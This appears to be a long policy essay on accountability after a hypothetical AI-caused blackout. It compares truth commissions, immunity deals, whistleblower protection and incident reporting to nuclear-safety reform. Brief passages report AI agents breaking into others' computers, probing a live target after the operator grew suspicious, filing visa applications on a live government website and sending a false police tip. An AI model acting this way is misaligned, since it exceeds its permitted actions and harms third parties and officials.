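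Brounéus did not assign witnesses at random, so the people who testified may already have been worse off in ways the survey missed. But the result agrees with the Sierra Leone experiment, which does not have that weakness. In interviews for *Truth-Telling as Talking Cure?* (2008), women who had testified described threats and harassment as well as painful memories. Other interviews in Rwanda found that some women felt relief as well as distress, so testifying does not harm everyone.

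Survivors' complaints about Sierra Leone's national commission were partly about money. According to Peters and Esala, some called it a "provocation" because it asked for their stories and gave them nothing in return.

### What became of the reparations

South Africa's commission recommended that the government pay each victim between R17,000 and R23,000 a year for six years. The government waited until 2003 and then paid some 17,000 people a single sum of R30,000 each (about $4,000 at the time), less than a third of what the commission had proposed. Amnesty for perpetrators, by contrast, took effect as soon as the commission's amnesty committee granted it.

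Many victims received no reparations because they had not given the commission a statement before it closed its list. Khulumani, a victims' group, says it has around 100,000 members, most of whom are not on the list. The reparations fund has grown to well over a billion rand, much of it unspent.

Sierra Leone did worse. Its commission recommended pensions, health care and education for victims, but the government had little money, and most recipients in the first round of payments got about $100, which the United Nations funded.

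Chile shows that a government can keep such a promise. Its commission reported in 1991 on people the dictatorship had killed or made to disappear. A year later, Congress gave their families monthly pensions and help with health care and education. A second commission, on torture and political imprisonment, led to pensions for about 28,000 survivors from 2005. Chile and South Africa were both richer than Sierra Leone. The main difference between them was that Chile's Congress soon put the payments into law, while South Africa's commission could only recommend them to a government with other priorities.

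If a commission on harm caused by AI could only make recommendations, it would run the same risk as South Africa's, so a levy on developers should be in place before victims start to testify.

### Business before the commission

In November 1997 the South African commission spent three days in Johannesburg hearing from businesses. It invited companies to take part and did not force them. Many sent submissions, but the multinational oil companies, among the largest foreign investors in the country, did not take part.

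Most of the companies that took part said that apartheid had damaged them, by raising costs, shrinking markets and leaving workers without skills. Trade unions, the ANC and some economists replied that business had profited from cheap labour that the law kept cheap. The commission largely agreed with the critics and divided companies' involvement into three degrees:

- Some businesses had helped to design or carry out apartheid policies. The commission's main example was the mining industry, which had worked with governments to control Black workers' movements and wages.
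- Others had sold the state products that they knew it would use for repression, as arms manufacturers did.
- The rest had made money in an economy built on apartheid without taking a direct part in it.

This scheme could be adapted to AI fairly easily. A developer that helped a government design an abusive surveillance system would belong in the first group, and one that knowingly sold the government a general model for that purpose would belong in the second. The third group is much too broad to be useful for assigning responsibility, since it would include almost every firm that uses AI.

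The hearings had few consequences for the companies. The commission suggested several ways business could pay, including a wealth tax and a one-off contribution of 1% of the value of every company on the Johannesburg stock exchange. In 2003, President Thabo Mbeki rejected a special tax on business. Companies put roughly R1 billion into a development fund, but they chose the amount themselves.

Victims then sued Ford, IBM and other multinationals in American courts. They accused IBM of supplying technology for identity documents that helped the government strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. In 2015 an appeals court ruled against them. It held that IBM could be liable only if it had acted with the purpose of supporting the abuses, and that knowing about them was not enough. The same rule would protect an AI developer that knew a government was using its model for abuses but sold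 it only to make money.

A different lawsuit got much further. In 2019 a South African court approved a settlement worth about R5 billion between gold-mining companies and workers who contracted lung disease in the mines. The claim was about dust, not apartheid, so the two cases are not strictly comparable. But several of the companies had been important in the industry the commission criticised most, and they paid far more after a court allowed the miners to sue as a group.

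In *Transitional Justice and Corporate Accountability from Below* (2020), Leigh Payne, Gabriel Pereira and Laura Bernal-Bermúdez found that truth commissions in about twenty countries had discussed companies' part in abuses and had together named more than 300 companies. Very few of those companies faced a judgment. Payne, Pereira and Bernal-Bermúdez argue that because business is powerful, victims' groups and inventive lawyers can hold it accountable only if they push hard and political conditions are favorable.

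Their best example is Argentina, where a truth commission published testimony in 1984 about the abduction of workers from a Ford factory near Buenos Aires. In 2018, after decades of pressure from the survivors, a court convicted two former Ford executives of helping the military to abduct 24 workers in 1976. The commission's record helped to keep the case going until then.

### Which AI failures would suit a truth commission

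The blackout would not need a truth commission, because it happened on one evening and everyone knows who died. A commission would be slower than a safety investigation or a public inquiry, and asking forty bereaved families to testify in public might hurt them without revealing anything new about the cause.

A commission makes more sense for harm that many people suffered separately over several years while those responsible denied it. Suppose several developers had known for years that their chatbots were making some vulnerable users suicidal. Each family would think its case was unusual. The companies would have settled the lawsuits one by one, on terms that kept the evidence secret, and their staff would have signed confidentiality agreements. A court would consider only the case in front of it, but a commission could collect thousands of statements, compare the companies and establish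 the pattern.

Biased decisions about loans, jobs or benefits could also qualify, particularly if hundreds of deployers had used the same model, because no single deployer's records would show the scale of the problem. The Horizon scandal was similar, and the British inquiry into it began with hearings in which subpostmasters described what had happened to them.

Near misses are harder for a truth commission to investigate because there are no victims to give statements, so it would have to rely entirely on insiders and company records. There may well be a pattern of unreported near misses, but a permanent investigator with the power to demand logs would be better at finding it.

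An AI commission would also start from a weaker political position than most earlier truth commissions. South Africa's commission investigated a government that had lost power. After an AI disaster, the developers would probably still be rich and in business, and the government investigating them might be one of their largest customers. The South African business hearings are therefore a better guide to how developers would behave than the testimony of former police officers. Companies would submit polished statements describing themselves as victims of a new and unpredictable technology, and foreign developers might not attend.

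A commission on AI would need to have and use the power to compel companies' documents and testimony. The law creating it should release employees from confidentiality agreements when they give evidence, and let the commission publish sealed settlements with the families' consent. The tobacco industry is an encouraging precedent for opening company files, although it did not involve a truth commission. In 1998, lawsuits by American states forced cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal documents, which showed that they had understood the dangers of smoking while denying them in public. Researchers still use the archive.

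A commission should hold separate hearings on regulators. It could ask why no single official had seen the complaints from different towns or different years, a question that a lawsuit against one developer is unlikely to answer. Officials should have to attend, since South Africa's judges stayed away from the truth commission's hearing on the legal system when attendance was voluntary.

Victims should be able to give statements in private or in writing, with counselling available for months afterwards. Public testimony should be voluntary, because the evidence from Sierra Leone and Rwanda doesn't justify promising people that it will make them feel better. The commission should keep its list of victims open while people are still discovering that an AI system harmed them. A person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, for example, may not learn of the error for years.

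## Immunity in exchange for testimony

The engineers and managers who know most about a disaster may also be the ones prosecutors most want to charge. In most democracies they can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Governments have sometimes persuaded people in this position to talk by promising to punish them less, or not at all. Their testimony can reveal facts that nobody would otherwise learn, but the victims lose some of the justice they could have had.

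"Immunity" can mean any of five bargains, and the people who make them give up and receive very different things.

| Bargain | What the person has to do | What they get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional amnesty (South Africa) | Fully disclose a politically motivated crime | Freedom from prosecution and civil suit | Excludes crimes committed for personal gain or out of malice |
| Use immunity (United States) | Answer questions under compulsion | Prosecutors can't use the answers, or evidence derived from them, against the witness | Prosecutors can still bring a case on independent evidence |
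| Leniency programme (cartels) | Be the first member to report the cartel, then cooperate | No criminal charges or fine | The firm still owes damages to its customers |
| Confidential safety reporting (NASA) | Report a mistake within ten days | No fine or licence suspension | Excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| Inquiry undertaking (Britain) | Give evidence to a public inquiry | Prosecutors don't use the witness's spoken evidence against them | Usually leaves documents open to prosecutors |

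### South Africa's conditional amnesty

The *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995), in section 20, required the truth commission's Amnesty Committee to grant amnesty to anyone who fully disclosed a political crime from past conflicts. To decide whether a crime was political, the committee considered the applicant's motive, whether an organisation had ordered or approved the act, and whether the act was out of proportion to its goal. Applicants did not have to apologise.

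The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission* (1995) gives the most widely quoted results. The committee received 7,112 applications, granted 849 and refused 5,392, and applicants withdrew the others. The number of applications is about right, but 849 is an interim count. Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* shows grants rising from 151 in August 1998 to 568 in December 1999, and the committee did not finish its hearings until May 2001. The final figure is usually given as 1,167 people granted amnesty, plus some who received it for only part of what they had confessed.

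That is about one applicant in six, but the average is misleading. Most of those refused were prisoners who claimed a political motive for ordinary crimes such as robbery, and the committee rejected them based on their written applications. State agents who applied succeeded far more often. Thirty members of one security police unit sought amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders, according to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*. The committee granted amnesty in 120 instances and refused it in nine.

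Five men from that unit were the first agents of the apartheid state to apply, and according to the museum, they rushed to do so to escape prosecution. They had good reason to worry. In 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had run a police death squad, and sentenced him to two life terms plus 212 years. Soldiers had less to fear, because that October another court acquitted a former defence minister, Magnus Malan, of murder over a 1987 massacre. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that only 31 members of the defence force applied, and only five of them for acts abroad, although it had heard of many abuses by the force in neighbouring countries.

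Politicians applied in larger numbers but told the commission less. As the 1997 deadline approached, the governing ANC submitted applications that included 40 from members of its national executive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas*. The party's leaders accepted collective responsibility without describing particular crimes. The committee granted them amnesty, but a court overturned the decision. The applications finally failed because, as the Truth and Reconciliation Commission explained, the leaders had not disclosed any offence. A chief executive who "takes full responsibility" for a blackout would likewise give investigators nothing to check.

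The commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who took very few of them to court. Most of the people who stayed away from the commission had therefore judged the risk of prosecution correctly, and South Africans would have less reason to believe a similar threat next time. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether politicians had blocked the cases.

### Use immunity and Oliver North

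The US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel such testimony if it promised not to use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. Prosecutors can still charge the witness, but they have to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources. With a two-thirds vote, a congressional committee can ask a court to order testimony on these terms. The Justice Department can delay the order for a few weeks but cannot veto it.

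Oliver North was a White House aide who helped sell arms secretly to Iran and send the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Under a grant of immunity, he testified to Congress for six days in July 1987, live on television. Prosecutors had sealed the evidence they already held, and they avoided the broadcasts. A jury convicted North in 1989 on three counts, including one of destroying documents.

The next year an appeals court set the convictions aside, because witnesses at the trial had watched North on television and might have drawn on his testimony. It told the trial judge to check their evidence line by line. North's former boss, Robert McFarlane, then said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and prosecutors dropped the case. The same court later overturned the convictions of John Poindexter, another of North's superiors, for similar reasons.

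After the blackout, Congress would want to hear from the developer's head of safety within weeks. If it granted immunity and televised the hearing, many of the company's employees would probably watch, and prosecutors would later have to show that the testimony had not influenced any of their witnesses. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by taking sworn statements from all potential witnesses before the hearing. The committee could also hear immunised witnesses in private, at least until any trial was over.

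Congress doesn't need to offer companies immunity to get their records, because an American company, unlike a person, has no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate itself. A committee should demand the logs and e-mails first, then decide whether it still needs anyone's testimony badly enough to put a prosecution at risk.

### The Grenfell undertaking

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 killed 72 people after flames spread through the building's new cladding. In early 2020, when the public inquiry was about to question the firms that had refurbished the tower, several witnesses indicated they would refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. At the chair's request, the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's spoken evidence against that witness, except in a prosecution for an offence such as lying to the inquiry. The promise did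 not cover documents, and prosecutors could still use what one witness said against another.

Many of the bereaved were angry, but the hearings went ahead. The final report, published in 2024, found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest about their products. The undertaking did not help with witnesses abroad. Several people from the French company that made the cladding stayed away, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign authorities. Engineers at an overseas AI developer might also stay away.

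It is too early to tell how much the promise has harmed the case for prosecution. Police waited for the final report before completing their own investigation, and in 2024 prosecutors said that decisions on charges would take until the end of 2026. The promise probably did less damage than this delay, because prosecutors can still use the documents, which are likely to be the best evidence in a case about building products. Documents should also be the best evidence in a case about a suppressed safety test.

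### Leniency for cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised that the first member to report a cartel before any investigation starts will face no charges, and neither will its employees who cooperate. The second firm to confess has no such guarantee, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

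Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) estimated that the American leniency policy reduced the rate at which firms formed cartels by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so Miller inferred these figures from 20 years of American cases. Discoveries rose when the policy began and then fell below their earlier level, which is what would happen if leniency first exposed old cartels and then discouraged new ones. The percentages depend on the model, but the pattern is fairly convincing.

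Later studies mostly show that leniency exposes cartels, but it is less clear that it prevents them. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that the EU's first programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear sign that it deterred cartels. Ailin Dong, Massimo Massa and Alminas Žaldokas (2019) compared 63 countries and found more convictions and lower profit margins after leniency laws passed. In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), leniency led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when people who reported a cartel also received a reward.

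Firms that win leniency still have to compensate their customers. American antitrust law normally triples damages, but since 2004 a firm with leniency that helps the claimants has had to pay only for the actual harm from its own sales. Even so, leniency applications worldwide fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020, according to OECD figures, and lawyers often blame the growth of private lawsuits.

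Leniency works because each firm has accomplices who might report it first. That could apply to AI if two developers had agreed to hide a flaw in their models, or if the grid operator and the developer had agreed to hide a bad test result. A developer hiding its own near miss has no accomplice who might report it first, so it has much less reason to come forward.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

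In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake, but they had told only their own company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

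In *Safe for Whom?*, published on CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. Accascina had entered restricted airspace after mistaking "remain clear" for a clearance, because another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. Nobody was hurt, but another pilot could easily make the same mistake.

Pilots who report an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still put the violation on their record. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent violation. NASA removes names from ordinary reports but sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

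The system has collected more than two million reports. Its effect on safety is hard to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

People who propose a version of this system for AI can easily overlook two of its features. It protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics, whereas most AI proposals concern companies. It also does not cover accidents. An engineer in the grid control room could use a similar scheme to report that the agent had sent a strange command that did no damage, but nobody could use it to escape punishment for the forty deaths in the blackout.

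### The witness's choice

Suppose an engineer at the developer knows that a manager suppressed a bad test result, and that the engineer helped. A new law offers amnesty for full disclosure. Let

- *p* be the chance of conviction if the engineer stays silent
- *S* be the sentence in years
- *c* be the cost of confessing, including disgrace and a ruined career, measured in the years of prison that the engineer would find equally bad
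- *r* be the chance that the authorities refuse the amnesty
- *q* be the chance of conviction after a refusal.

Silence costs *pS* on average. Confession costs *c* for certain, plus an average of *rqS* from the risk of refusal. Confessing therefore pays when

*pS* > *c* + *rqS*.

Suppose an engineer faces a 5-year sentence (*S*) if convicted, and applying for immunity carries a burden (*c*) equivalent to 0.5 years in prison. The chance of refusal (*r*) is 20%, and the chance of conviction after a refusal (*q*) is 90%. Applying is worthwhile if the expected sentence without applying exceeds 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.4 years, which means the chance of conviction without applying (*p*) must exceed 1.4 / 5 = 0.28. If prosecutors cannot use a failed application, a refusal leaves the chance of conviction unchanged, so *q* = *p*. The condition then becomes *p* > *c* / ((1 − *r*)*S*) = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

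Protecting failed applications thus more than halves the threat of conviction that the state needs, but some threat is still necessary. Even if amnesty were certain (*r* = 0), the engineer would apply only if they expected at least a 10% chance of conviction otherwise. Executives after Boeing's crashes and the Fukushima disaster probably faced a lower risk, since the courts convicted none of them. An amnesty offered in similar circumstances would attract few applicants, however generous its terms.

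The other way to get people to confess is to reduce what they lose by confessing. If reporting is confidential and does not threaten the engineer's job, *c* might fall to 0.1, and a 2.5% chance of conviction would be enough to induce a confession when failed applications are protected. This helps explain why NASA's system can attract so many reports of mistakes that the FAA would probably never have noticed.

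One person's confession can raise the risk of punishment for everyone else. If a colleague's testimony would raise an engineer's risk from 5% to 40%, the engineer has to guess whether the colleague will testify. Setting a deadline, or offering immunity only to the first applicant, encourages people to come forward.

The model assumes the engineer is purely selfish, although some people confess because they feel guilty. It still predicts quite well who applied for amnesty in South Africa. People with the strongest evidence against them have the most to gain from an amnesty. At an AI company, these would probably be the staff who signed the test reports, while an executive who gave instructions only in conversation could stay silent with little risk. An amnesty should therefore require applicants to say who gave the orders, and prosecutors should follow up on what applicants tell them.

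### Victims and the fairness of amnesty

Amnesty in South Africa also took away the victims' right to sue. The families of several murdered activists challenged this in the Constitutional Court in *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996). One was the family of Steve Biko, who died in 1977 after police beat him in custody. The families argued that the constitution gave them a right to have a court settle their disputes.

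The court ruled against them. It held that the interim constitution had provided for amnesty. It also reasoned that without amnesty the killers would have no reason to tell the truth, and many families would get neither the facts nor a conviction. The court accepted that the state could limit how much it owed a few claimants so that it could spend its money on wider reparations. The government then paid victims much less than the truth commission recommended.

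Biko's family also got little from the bargain. The committee refused amnesty to the policemen involved because it found that they had not told the truth. In 2003 the authorities announced that they had too little evidence to charge the policemen.

The court's argument is much weaker for an AI-caused disaster. South Africa was trying to end a conflict without a coup, and its prosecutors could not have handled thousands of old crimes. A country investigating a blackout has working courts, a single event to deal with, and companies that may be able to pay. Barring the families' lawsuits would mostly save the developer money at the families' expense. If legislators offer an amnesty to people at an AI company, they should not bar civil claims against the company.

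In *Truth, Justice, and Reconciliation* (2002), Gibson used an experiment within the South African survey to test what makes an amnesty seem fair. Interviewers told people a short story about a man who received amnesty for a political crime, and varied the details at random. Most people thought the amnesty was unfair to the victims. They found it less unfair if the families received compensation, could describe publicly what they had suffered, or got a sincere apology.

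These were reactions to a story about strangers, and real victims may be harder to satisfy. But two of the three improvements are easy to write into a law: families could speak at every amnesty hearing, and compensation could come first. A legal requirement to apologise would be less useful, because nobody would know whether the apology was sincere.

### Offers for engineers, executives, companies and officials

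To testify after the blackout, most engineers would need only a promise that prosecutors would not use what they said against them. Few would face a serious risk of prison, because ordinary carelessness is usually not a crime. But they might not know that, and their lawyers would tell them to say nothing. The state would give up little by making the promise, and investigators could learn how the developer really made its decisions.

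Executives, by contrast, are the most likely defendants, and North's case shows how easily early immunity can ruin a serious prosecution. Prosecutors should see what they can learn from documents and junior staff before they offer an executive anything. Full amnesty would be hard to justify unless the executive could reveal a continuing danger, such as the same fault in agents running other grids.

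Companies should get at most a reduced fine, and only if they reported the problem before anyone else knew about it, fixed it and kept the evidence. As in cartel cases, the discount should not reduce the damages owed to victims. A company's deal also should not automatically protect its managers. American cartel leniency protects employees who cooperate, but a firm in a cartel is exposing a conspiracy with others, while an AI developer would mainly be exposing itself.

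The official who waived the grid test would probably not face prosecution for an honest decision, so immunity would be of little use to them. They would be more afraid of losing their job or pension. A better offer would be protection from dismissal for officials who disclosed what they knew within, say, a month, except those who had lied or taken a bribe. The regulator should have no say in these deals, because the testimony would be about its own conduct.

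### Whistleblowers who did nothing wrong

Some of the most useful witnesses have committed no offence, so their *p* in the calculation is zero and immunity gives them nothing. Their decision depends only on what they would lose by speaking. They need protection from dismissal, lawsuits and the loss of their shares.

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people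 who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who blow the whistle since January 2026. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it also covers warnings about danger only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

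An engineer who had predicted the blackout accurately might not have qualified for protection. Forty deaths alone would fall below the law's threshold, and much of the $10 billion would be lost business rather than the property damage the law counts. It would be strange to expect an engineer to estimate casualties before deciding whether it was safe to speak.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar by protecting AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the country's security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody had broken the law. American federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential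 channel for reporting AI incidents but includes no protection for employees who use it. By mid-September, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills its committees had cleared that summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so a worker who reports a danger that the Act doesn't mention may have no protection.

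A legal right to keep one's job can be hard to enforce. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that she was dismissed for objecting.

Rewards might encourage employees to report problems. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care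 may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Governments could offer employees of AI companies a share of any fine if they report promptly, so that nobody gains by waiting for a small problem to grow and bring a larger fine.

### Candid reports and lawsuits

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. This information can prevent another accident, but it can also cause the company to lose a lawsuit over the one it describes. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such details are valuable to claimants and prosecutors.

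Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks this is why companies have not contributed to a shared record of AI failures. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might well make products safer. But if lawyers control the records, the company may claim that the records are confidential legal advice, and the families of the forty might never see them.

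It is unclear how much the fear of lawsuits stops companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI revealed six more incidents in September 2026, when it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. Neither company had been promised immunity, but both were already under intense scrutiny, and neither was admitting that anyone had died. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the company noticed this in late September and told the police in early October, so a willingness to disclose is of little use unless companies also check their logs.

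### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), names NASA's system as an example and promises a focus on learning rather than blame.

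Members would have to report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator became suspicious. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would send SAFE an initial report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also keep records of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. A member would have to report an incident even if it believed the target was only a simulation, a rule that fits the events of July.

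SAFE as drafted contains no formal legal protection, Axios reports, so it avoids the obvious objection to immunity, which is that companies would gain it for telling the public what they ought to disclose anyway. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. SAFE's weakness is that companies are asked to write down damaging facts and get only other members' reports in return. Nvidia's representatives told Axios that companies were keen to share, but no expensive incident has yet tested that willingness. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

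SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA, because reports would go to a body made up of the industry's own members, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, and would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication was safe. That seems right, since a small firm running an open model needs the warning as much as any member does.

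Others want legal protection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends pilot schemes to protect companies that report early and candidly. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports liability for severe harms and opposes blanket protection. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after so many failures in one summer.

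The objection to immunity is strong wherever the law already requires a report, because the public would be granting immunity in exchange for information it is already owed. But existing duties leave large gaps. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. It could be reasonable to offer protection in exchange for information that falls into such a gap. Kara also wants to make near misses reportable by law, and if legislators agree, there will be much less information left to obtain this way.

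A workable compromise would let claimants obtain an AI developer's logs, test results and e-mails, but not its later explanation of what went wrong. American law has taken this approach with hospitals since 2005. A hospital's analysis of a medical error generally stays out of lawsuits if it was sent to an approved safety organisation, but the patient's medical records do not. The rule barring NTSB reports from lawsuits works in a similar way.

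The protection should lapse if the report is late or false, or if the developer did not preserve the evidence. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attack on an agent develops slowly. A developer that wants protection for its report could agree to keep them for several years. As in aviation, the protection should not cover deliberate violations or fatal incidents.

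## Reforming regulators and industry practice

Finding the cause of a disaster and punishing the people responsible will not prevent the next one unless somebody also changes how the industry works and who supervises it. Governments tried this after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, with widely varying results. American nuclear plants became much safer after 1979, while offshore drilling got a new regulator with many of the old one's weaknesses.

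### Three Mile Island

Two weeks after the partial meltdown, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its October 1979 report strongly criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress had created the NRC in 1974 to take over safety from an agency that also promoted nuclear power, but the Kemeny Commission found that much of the staff had kept the old agency's attitudes. They concentrated on licensing new plants and paid too little attention to problems at existing ones.

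In September 1977, a relief valve jammed open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level much as operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania later did. The reactor was running at low power and they noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, so no harm followed. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident there in March 1979.

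After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. It then required better simulator training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for nearby towns, and it stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter and Congress kept the commissioners but gave their chair more power.

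In December 1979 the power companies also founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies. The team watches people work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The grade and the report are confidential.

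Reactor performance improved substantially. The average number of safety-significant events per reactor fell from 2.4 in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. Over the same twenty years, the share of its maximum output that a typical plant could supply rose from 63% to almost 90%.

Nobody can say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC's new rules and INPO's inspections reached every plant at about the same time. Operators also gained experience, and from the late 1990s specialist companies bought many of the reactors. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that these reactors became no less safe, and by some measures safer. But most of the fall in significant events came before those sales.

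### Why peer pressure worked

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' position after 1979, when they realised that another accident anywhere might turn the public against every reactor in the country. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the worst-performing company ran its plant.

At an annual meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), chief executives learned in front of one another which plants had earned the best and worst grades. Rees argued that embarrassment before their peers moved these executives more than a fine would have. It also helped that most power companies then had local monopolies. They did not compete for customers, so they lost nothing by lending each other engineers or admitting mistakes.

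INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the backing of a regulator with real power.

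The chemical industry is a useful comparison. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies had learned that one company's accident could disgrace them all. They adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or penalties. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers.

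Even the nuclear arrangement broke down in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a metal lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by 31 December, but after the owner objected, they let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. The extension was very similar to the waiver in the blackout case, although the NRC was one of the more capable regulators in the world.

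### Fukushima

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's owner.

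The commission was describing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. TEPCO knew more about its reactors than the officials did, and officials could look forward to jobs in the industry. With such influences, bribery is rarely necessary. In the early 1990s, a government safety panel considered whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of electrical power, the kind of failure that disabled the cooling at Fukushima in 2011. The panel decided that they did not need to, and asked the power companies to help draft the explanation.

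In the English edition of the report, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that blaming a whole culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions, an instance of the problem of many hands on a national scale.

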